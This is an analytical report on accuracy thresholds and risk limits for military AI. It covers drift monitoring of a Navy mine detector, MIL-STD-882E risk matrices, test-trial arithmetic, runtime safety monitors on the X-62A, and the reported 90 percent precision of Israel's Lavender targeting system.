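A gap of 0.15 would raise an alarm with 200 images in each set, where the limit is 0.136, but not with 50, where the limit is 0.27.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. A formula called a kernel gives each pair of images a similarity, often between 0 and 1. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the recent images − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

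If the two sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. With averages of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.20. To check whether 0.20 is unusual, the team shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 0.20 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

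AMMO monitors embeddings as well. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes comparing sensor data with training data and alerting developers to inconsistencies. It does not name the statistic used or the value that triggers an alert, so an outsider cannot tell how large a change the Navy would notice.

### A shift just below the alarm

All the figures in this example are invented. Testers measured a detector on a mix of sand, gravel and rock, and the drones then moved to a rockier area.

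| Seabed | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = 0.102 | 0.95 |
| Gravel | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Rock | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.139 | 0.60 |

The index is 0.24, just below the customary alarm value of 0.25. If mines are equally common on each type of seabed, overall recall changes as follows:

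before: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.865

after: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.795

A mission that requires a recall of 0.80 should now stop using the detector, even though no alarm has gone off, but one that requires 0.75 can keep using it.

If the drones cover the whole area once and the Navy removes every mine they find, the fall of seven percentage points increases the share of mines left by about half, from 13.5 to 20.5 percent. The chance that one of the seven ships hits a mine would rise from about 29 to 41 percent with as many mines as Pokrant assumed off Kuwait, and from 3.4 to 5.1 percent with a tenth as many.

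Two passes would leave 6.8 percent of mines undetected, based on a separate calculation for each seabed. If every mine had the same 20.5 percent chance of escaping each pass, only 4.2 percent would remain. The second pass helps less than that because the mines that escape the first are mostly on rock, where the detector is weakest. Nearly all the mines left after both passes are also on rock. The 6.8 percent figure assumes that a mine missed once is no harder to find the next time, and would be higher if it were harder.

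The index is a poor guide to the harm because its formula does not include recall. If the drones moved from the rockier area to the sandier one instead, the index would still be 0.24, but recall would improve. If gravel replaced half of the sand in the original mix, the index would be 0.32, which would trigger the alarm even though recall had fallen only from 0.865 to about 0.85.

A team that knows the recall on each type of seabed can calculate an alarm value from the recall its mission requires. When rock replaces sand, recall falls to 0.80 at a drift index of about 0.21 and to 0.75 at about 0.67. The customary alarm value of 0.25 is therefore too high for a mission that requires 0.80 and far too low for one that requires 0.75. These values hold only when rock replaces sand, so it would be simpler to monitor the share of each seabed type and recalculate the expected recall.

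### Where 0.25 comes from

The alarm value is a rule of thumb from credit scoring. Lenders use the index to check whether current applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build a scoring formula. By convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and one above 0.25 suggests the formula needs review. Some analysts use 0.20 as the upper cutoff. These cutoffs are not based on the cost of a bad loan or the harm from a missed mine.

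It also ignores the number of observations. Two random samples from the same seabed will differ a little, so the index is above zero even without drift. With n and m images in the two samples and B categories, it behaves approximately like

(1/n + 1/m) × a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

The chi-squared distribution is a standard one with published tables, which give the value that the index would exceed by chance in 5 percent of comparisons:

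| Images in each sample | 3 categories | 10 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With 10 categories and 50 images in each sample, an alarm set at an index of 0.25 would go off more than half the time even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 images in each sample, an index of 0.10 would be strong evidence of a real change, but the usual rule would put it at the edge of "little change".

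Sampling also affects the seabed example. Even with a very large reference, a window of 200 recent images would typically give an index between about 0.10 and 0.38 when the true value is 0.24, so the alarm has close to an even chance of going off.

One remedy is to set the alarm at a value that chance alone would rarely exceed, for example in 1 percent of checks. But with tens of thousands of images, this would flag changes too small to matter in practice. A sensible rule would therefore also require the change to be large enough to matter for recall.

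All these calculations assume that images are independent, but sonar images are not. A drone moving in a straight line records the same patch of rock many times, so 1,000 consecutive images may carry as little information about the area as a few dozen scattered ones. Teams that ignore this will get more false alarms than the table implies.

### False alarms against delay

The size of the window determines how quickly an alarm can sound. Suppose the drones move abruptly from the original mix to one with 20 percent sand, 30 percent gravel and 50 percent rock. At first, most images in the window still come from the old area. The index reaches 0.25 once about 68 percent come from the new one.

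| Window | New images needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 images | 14 | about 8% |
| 50 images | 34 | about 0.2% |
| 1,000 images | 680 | negligible |

These figures use the same approximation, which is rough for the smallest window, and assume a large reference set and independent images. A team that checked 20 new images every hour would get a false alarm about twice a day. With a window of 1,000 images, the drones could search a lot of rocky seabed before anyone knew the detector was missing more mines.

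Tracking more quantities also produces more false alarms. If a team tests ten unrelated features at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm at each check is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The right balance between false and late alarms depends on the consequences of each, as it does when choosing a decision threshold. An analyst may spend an hour looking at images after a false drift alarm, or the alarm may hold up a convoy. A late alarm may mean that ships enter a channel that holds more mines than their commander believes. A peacetime survey can use a short window and be interrupted often. In the Iraqi waterway, where 24 hours were available, even one false alarm could have used up much of that time.

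### Missed mines leave no record

Comparing inputs cannot measure recall, because that requires knowing where the mines are. In operations, the Navy mainly learns whether the objects that the detector flags are mines. Sailors review those images, and a diver or another drone may inspect the object, so the Navy can estimate precision in the field. When the detector misses a mine, usually nobody checks, and the miss remains unknown until another search finds the mine or a ship hits it.

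The number of detections can fall because the detector has drifted or because there are fewer mines. In an area with 100 mines, the drift in the seabed example would reduce the number found from about 87 to about 80. A detector with no drift would also find about 80 if the area had 92 mines.

The model's confidence is available without labels, but it can be badly wrong, as with the Air Force recogniser. Recalculating recall from the seabed shares works only while recall on each seabed stays the same. If the enemy introduces a mine that is harder to recognise among rocks, and recall there falls from 0.60 to 0.40, overall recall drops from 0.795 to 0.715. That fails both missions' requirements, but the seabed index stays at 0.24. A monitor of embeddings might detect the new mine's shape, but mines appear in so few images that the change could easily be missed among thousands of pictures of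 empty seabed.

To measure recall directly, the Navy could lay dummy mines in the area and count how many the drones find. If they found 48 of 60, the true recall could be from about 68 to 88 percent, too wide a range to tell whether it met either requirement. The Navy would need about 200 dummies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recall from 86.5 to 79.5 percent. It would also have to place them on the same mix of seabeds as the real mines and make them resemble the enemy's.

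A cheaper method is to search the same area with a second, different sensor. If the second sensor finds 75 mines and the first had found 60 of those, the first sensor's recall is about 60 / 75, or 80 percent. This works if the two sensors miss mines for unrelated reasons. Both may miss a mine buried in mud, and the estimate would then be too high.

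## Fixed probability limits for accidents in MIL-STD-882E

The Navy accepts a different level of mine risk for each operation, but the US military has one scale, covering all systems, for accidents involving its own equipment, such as a drone crashing or a gun firing by itself. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out this scale and rates each risk by severity and probability. The rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

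### The risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E calls an accident a mishap, meaning an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, property damage or environmental harm. Engineers list the hazards that could lead to a mishap and assign each one a severity category. A hazard belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, and there is a similar scale for environmental damage.

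| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

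They then estimate how likely the mishap is and read the risk level from a matrix:

| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
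| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fatal hazard is rated at least Medium risk, however unlikely it is, unless it is completely removed. The standard has a sixth probability level, Eliminated, for removed hazards.

Most of the figures come from an appendix that is guidance only. The mandatory text describes the levels in words, but adds that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. According to a presentation on the standard's history from the defence industry association NDIA, a committee chose the numbers. There were too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so the committee jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure from munitions work that seemed "unapproachable". As a result, a fatal hazard with a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring gets the same Serious rating as one with a 1 in 900,000 chance.

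The rating also depends on the unit of exposure, which can be a flight hour, a missile firing or the life of one item. Suppose a fault has a chance of 5 in 10 million of destroying an aircraft in any flight hour. The probability per hour is Improbable, so the risk is Medium. Over a life of 8,000 hours, the chance rises to 0.4 percent, which is Occasional and makes the risk High. In a fleet of 500 such aircraft, the expected loss over that life is two. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which unit they chose.

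### Who may accept a risk

The level of risk in the matrix determines who may accept it, and no cell forbids a system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, the programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks. A programme executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes, may accept Serious risks, and the acquisition executive of the service or the department may accept High risks. A representative of the users must also agree to Serious and High risks. A programme manager who cannot show that the probability of a fatal hazard is below the limit of one in a million must therefore ask a superior to accept the risk.

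The limits are the same for every mission, but the mission can change how severe an accident is. If a $5 million drone crashes in an empty desert, the accident is Critical. A crash in a city could kill someone, so it would be Catastrophic. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 5,000, the risk is Medium in the desert and Serious in the city. The matrix is therefore a risk-tiered threshold, since uses with equally severe consequences face the same limit.

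Local practice can loosen MIL-STD-882E, which allows such changes with formal approval. The U.S. Air Force lets its AEDC test complex treat a Serious risk as Medium, which a group or division head there may accept. The complex's commander may accept High risks without consulting anyone outside, and higher safety offices hear of it afterwards, within five working days. Two organisations can then use the same word for different risks, though the changes may make sense for a test site that knows its own equipment.

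An acceptance is also valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment, according to another presentation published by NDIA. Retraining a model changes the configuration, and sending it to a new theatre changes the environment. On a strict reading, either change would require a new acceptance.

### Software without a failure probability

The Department of Defense does not ask programmes to assign a failure probability to software. It says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a worn bearing from data on other bearings, but most software is written for one application, and any design errors are present from the start.

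Programmes instead combine the severity of a possible mishap with the degree of control that the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: no safeguard can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
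| Redundant: a person or another system must complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing. A programme that skips the work for index 1 must record a High risk, which it can fix or submit for acceptance.

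This approach is reasonable for conventional software, where reading the code can reveal the error. It is much less useful for a neural network, because a team could complete every task for index 1 and still not know how the network would respond to an input unlike its training data.

A second method in the standard's guidance suits learned models better because it relies on counting barriers to an accident, which engineers can do without understanding the software. They rate a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

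### Revisions and guidance on AI

The current version is still the 2012 text with one set of amendments, Change 1, from September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists it as the latest. Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) explains that the main purpose of the change was to add requirements for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon wanted safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as aborting an attack after launch. The amendments that Hales lists do not mention AI.

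A full revision of MIL-STD-882E has been under discussion since 2021. A Pentagon working group first looked for a civilian standard to replace it. The group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth evaluating in detail, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts then found 62 gaps in the military standard. The Pentagon's AI office has a place on the working group. As of October 2024, a new edition, 882F, still needed a recommendation from the group and approval from a higher council.

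Guidance on AI exists outside the standard. The Pentagon's guide to safety principles for unmanned systems includes an assessment of AI and autonomy, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Pentagon's AI office, propose in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that each programme build a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They adopt the standard's definition of risk but let the developer choose how to assess it.

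### The limit in civil aviation

Civil aviation has a stricter and better-founded limit. US and European regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a military programme also counts per flight hour, this is a thousand times stricter than the MIL-STD-882E limit for Improbable.

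The regulators worked from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. The regulators therefore set a target of one accident per ten million flight hours for all such faults together. They assumed that each aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each.

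The civil limit also varies, but by type of aircraft. US guidance has allowed one catastrophic failure per million flight hours for the simplest single-engine planes. Like the Pentagon, civil regulators require more rigorous software development where the consequences of failure are worse, and do not ask for a failure probability for software. For airliners, they also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

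### Trials needed to show a low failure rate

Testing alone cannot establish limits this low. Suppose a system succeeds in each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system is at least as reliable as R, testers need enough trials that a system just at R would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

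Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Required success probability | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.999999 | About 3 million |
| 0.999999999 | About 3 billion |

For high values of R, the required number of failure-free trials is close to 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. The same formula gave the 150 faultless strike nominations needed to show 98 percent precision. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed to show a failure rate of no more than one in a million rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

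Ten aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need 300 years to complete 3 million hours. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) states that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours. The formula requires far fewer, 3 billion, even for the airliner limit, but no air force could fly that many test hours either.

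Even 3 million failure-free trials may be weak evidence that a learned component meets the limit, because the formula assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions the system will meet in service. Suppose a flight controller passes every test but is never tested in icing. If icing occurs in one mission hour in 10,000 and the controller loses the aircraft in half of those hours, its real failure rate is 1 in 20,000 mission hours, which is 50 times the limit.

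Trials are also often related, like the Navy's consecutive sonar images. If three million video frames come from 1,000 flights, and the frames in each flight tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence amounts to 1,000 trials and supports a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000 flights. A simulator can supply any number of trials, but they only show how the system behaves in the simulator.

Two further problems are particular to military AI. An enemy looks for the inputs that cause failures, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones. Testers also have to start their trials over each time a model is retrained. At the Navy's pace of retraining every six days, they would need 3 million new trials about 60 times a year.

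### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force has nevertheless let learned controllers fly a fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

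The programme ended that series with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. At 1,200 miles per hour an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second, so a pilot would have had little time to notice an error and react.

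This record provides little evidence about the agents' reliability. Even 21 flights without a failure, all testing the same software, would show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate was at least 87 percent. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights.

The case for letting the agents fly depended largely on the protections around them. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the X-62A confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves room for a pilot to recover. If the aircraft crosses a preset limit, a safety trip switches off the experimental controller and restores the normal F-16 controls. The trip responds to the state of the aircraft, so its designers do not need to know why the neural network gave a bad command.

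### Runtime monitors

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. A separate monitor checks the system during operation and intervenes when it nears a limit. Some monitors switch to a prepared safety manoeuvre and then return control, while others keep control for longer. A third kind filters the controller's commands, changing them only as much as safety requires.

A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the limit is one crash per million flight hours. The learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to correct one such command in 10,000. The crash rate is then

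1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million per hour

Testers could support the first figure with about 300 hours without a dangerous command. The second would take about 30,000 dangerous commands, all corrected, but testers can generate those on purpose and many of them on the ground. (Each figure would have 95 percent confidence, and the two together somewhat less.)

The saving in trials disappears if the controller gets worse. In unfamiliar conditions it might give a dangerous command every hour, which would raise the crash rate a hundredfold. To still meet the limit, the monitor could fail only once in a million commands, and testers would again need 3 million trials. Whether a monitor with a measured failure rate is safe enough therefore depends on how the controller behaves. A mathematical proof that covers every possible command would remove that dependence.

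Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a filter of this kind, called Guardrails, and flew it on the X-62A. It constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as a return to level flight. Let h be the distance from the nearest limit, positive when the aircraft is inside it, and let h_b be a similar measure for a smaller region in which the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The safety margin is

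margin = min(lowest h during the manoeuvre, h_b at its end)

Suppose the floor is 5,000 feet and an aircraft at 8,000 feet is diving at 500 feet per second. If pulling out takes 2,500 feet, the aircraft's lowest point will be 5,500 feet, so its margin is only 500 feet even though it is still 3,000 feet above the floor. One more second of diving would use up that margin.

Guardrails blends the two commands as the margin shrinks:

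command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ rises from 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over. The formula is the same whether the first command comes from a person or a neural network.

In five flights the team tried 14 scenarios with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter prevented it every time. Fourteen successes alone would show a reliability of only about 81 percent, so the argument for a strict limit depends on the proof. The proof assumes that the team's mathematical model of the aircraft is accurate and that the backup manoeuvre works. The flights are useful mainly because they tested those assumptions, and did so harder than ordinary flying would, since the pilot was trying to break the limits.

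Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network, paired with a related monitor, flew a model of the X-62A and had to avoid another aircraft. The published evidence thus covers learned controllers behind simpler safety trips in real flight and behind a filter in simulation.

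A monitor also needs a limit that it can measure reliably. An altimeter measures height without relying on the neural network, though a faulty altimeter could give wrong readings to both the network and the monitor. No comparable instrument shows whether a truck belongs to the enemy. A monitor for a targeting system could enforce a map boundary or a minimum distance from a known hospital, but it could not catch a misidentified truck in an area where attacks are allowed.

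### Accidents and mission performance

The matrix covers only accidents, so it sets no requirement for how well a system performs its task. A reconnaissance drone could have an excellent safety rating after flying a million hours without a mishap, even if it failed to detect every tank it was sent to find. A monitor can also make the task harder, for example by turning an aircraft away from a boundary just before it photographs its target.

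An attack on misidentified civilians is harder to classify, because the attack was intended but killing civilians was not. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify the requirements that apply to it, but Hales mentions no probability limit for such harm.

The existing limits would be extremely hard to meet for strike nominations. At 98 percent precision, 2 nominations in 100 are wrong. If each wrong nomination could kill a civilian, the hazard would be Catastrophic and Probable, which is a High risk. The risk would still be High at 99.9 percent precision, and a Medium rating would require fewer than one wrong nomination in a million. Human review would lower the probability of a death, but testers would have to measure by how much.

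Kapusta and colleagues widen the definition of harm to include damage to "mission outcomes". A missed target could then count as a mishap, and the matrix would cover performance as well as safety. But the standard's severity categories cover deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, not mission failure. Someone would have to decide how severe it is to miss a launcher or a truck, and the answer would differ between a routine patrol and the first night of a war.

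## The reported 90 percent accuracy figure for Israel's Lavender system

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that their army approved the use of a target list from a system called Lavender after a check found that about one name in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denies much of their account. If each wrong name could lead to a civilian's death, MIL-STD-882E would rate a one-in-ten error rate as Frequent, its highest probability level. Forces rarely disclose the measured accuracy that persuaded them to use an AI system in combat.

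### What the officers described

For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and led to the war, the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had previously done this only to senior commanders. Analysts used to build the case against each such target by hand, which they could do for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands.

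Lavender reportedly gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for them in everyone else. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain some confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians in the data, developers cannot simply count how many civilians would score above a given cut-off.

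+972 Magazine reported that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, confirming that the target was a man.

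A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. The number changed with the cut-off and with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Lavender marked the 37,000 people, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The officers also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. Another said everyone Lavender had marked was entered into the programs that tracked targets to their homes, but only some weeks later. If the first officer is right, the 90 percent figure influenced far fewer strikes than the size of the list suggests.

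### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described what the newspaper called a system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

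The IDF also said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that commanders use the information they have before the strike to judge whether the harm is excessive. It said it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, that most are precision-guided, and that aircraft can also release unguided bombs accurately. It added that it investigates exceptional incidents and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields. It "outright rejects" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

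The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *‘NAZA’*, which Abraham and Szor (2026) say is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the IDF's response. The IDF said that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. It described Lavender as a database that "assists intelligence analysts" and said that binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also said that the interviewees mostly knew the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest, and that its own assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

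The accounts may differ partly because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what people did. A directive could require an independent examination even if officers in a busy operations room spent only 20 seconds on each name. But the accounts directly conflict on whether the software predicts who is a militant. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described rating Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the lecture makes the IDF's blanket denial harder to accept.

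Both sides agree that a database called Lavender exists and that analysts use it, but the officers remain the only source for the 90 percent figure, the 37,000 figure and the moving cut-off. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which makes errors more plausible but does not confirm an error rate.

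### Precision at one cut-off

The checkers reportedly sampled only people Lavender had already selected, so the 90 percent figure measures precision. Estimating recall would have required checking people with low scores too. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list at its peak, Lavender had wrongly marked 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, a false-positive rate of only 0.16 percent. Even this low rate makes one name in ten wrong because the base rate is low.

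The exact sample size is unknown. With 300 names, a number used here only for illustration, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The true precision could then be from 86.6 to 93.4 percent, so the system may have wrongly marked between about 2,400 and 5,000 people. To show with 95 percent confidence that precision was at least 90 percent, the checkers would have needed about 279 correct names out of 300, or 93 percent.

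A change in the cut-off could matter far more than sampling error. In this invented example, the army checks a list of 20,000 and later lowers the cut-off to get more names:

| | People marked | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by the lower cut-off | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

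The people added by lowering the cut-off have lower scores, so a larger share of them are likely to be wrongly identified. If an officer lowers the cut-off because the first 20,000 names have run out, all the new names come from the second row, where four in ten are wrong, even though the check on file still shows 90 percent accuracy. No published account gives the cut-off the army used for its check or mentions a second check after the cut-off changed. Under the cost-ratio rule from the discussion of Project Maven, a shortage of targets is also a poor reason to lower the cut-off, because it does not make a wrongful strike less harmful.

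### What counted as correct

+972 Magazine describes the check in one passage as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but in another it treats the errors as cases where the person marked was not in Hamas's military wing. The difference is large because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and police. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

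Suppose the checkers counted 270 of 300 names as correct, and 30 of those were police or civil defence workers. If only fighters count as correct, the score falls to 240 out of 300, or 80 percent. The estimated number of people wrongly marked doubles to 7,400 without any change in the software.

The checkers also had to judge each name from intelligence, which can be wrong. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when an operative gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker who relied on the same phone records could easily have repeated the mistake and marked the name correct. The 20-second check could not catch this mistake if the phone's new owner was a man.

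Even a correct name can lead to a strike on the wrong people. If 90 percent of names are correct, the army finds the right house for 95 percent of those, and the person is at home in 90 percent of those cases, about 77 percent of strikes (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90) hit the intended kind of target. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target was not there.

Precision also excludes the other people killed in a strike. One officer gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. If 90 percent of the targets were correctly identified, 100 strikes that killed everyone in such houses would kill 90 operatives, 10 misidentified people and 1,000 others. Perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths only from 1,010 to 1,000. The officers said the army at first allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and B. said the limit dropped to five after a week and later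 rose again. The IDF denies that such fixed limits existed. If they did, they affected civilian deaths far more than a few percentage points of precision would have.

Some readers thought 90 percent was good. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* guesses, without data, that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan misidentified militants considerably more often. It is fair to ask how often human analysts would have been wrong. As with Maven, the comparison would also need to account for volume, since a system that names ten times as many people at half the error rate makes five times as many errors. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) reports that the army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

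### What the law requires of each attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules that bear on an accuracy threshold:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets and attack only the latter. The rule is in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It is also customary law, so it binds states outside that treaty, including Israel.
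- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify a target. Dorsey (2025) argues that they must exhaust these duties before and during any judgement of proportionality.
- Proportionality: commanders must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

No accuracy percentage can satisfy these rules by itself, because the rules apply to each attack and the percentage describes a whole list. Suppose a list is 99 percent precise, but an analyst has a recording which suggests that a marked man's phone now belongs to his brother. The list's overall precision does not entitle the analyst to ignore the recording. If an hour of drone surveillance would settle the matter and a drone is available, the duty to take precautions requires that surveillance. The proportionality of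 the strike depends on who else is in the house, which a score for the man does not measure.

A force could also lawfully use a list on which only 30 percent of the names were correct, if analysts treated the names as leads and investigated each one before any attack. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), analysts can reportedly see the raw intelligence behind suggestions from Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets, and judge them independently. Officers said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's suggestions.

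A measured error rate still matters legally as evidence of what a commander knew. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong has a strong reason to check every name.

### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree on how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold at which the attacker is "certain enough". Others think it should vary with circumstances such as the time available and the danger of waiting. Only a fixed standard could in theory be expressed as a percentage, and no treaty gives one.

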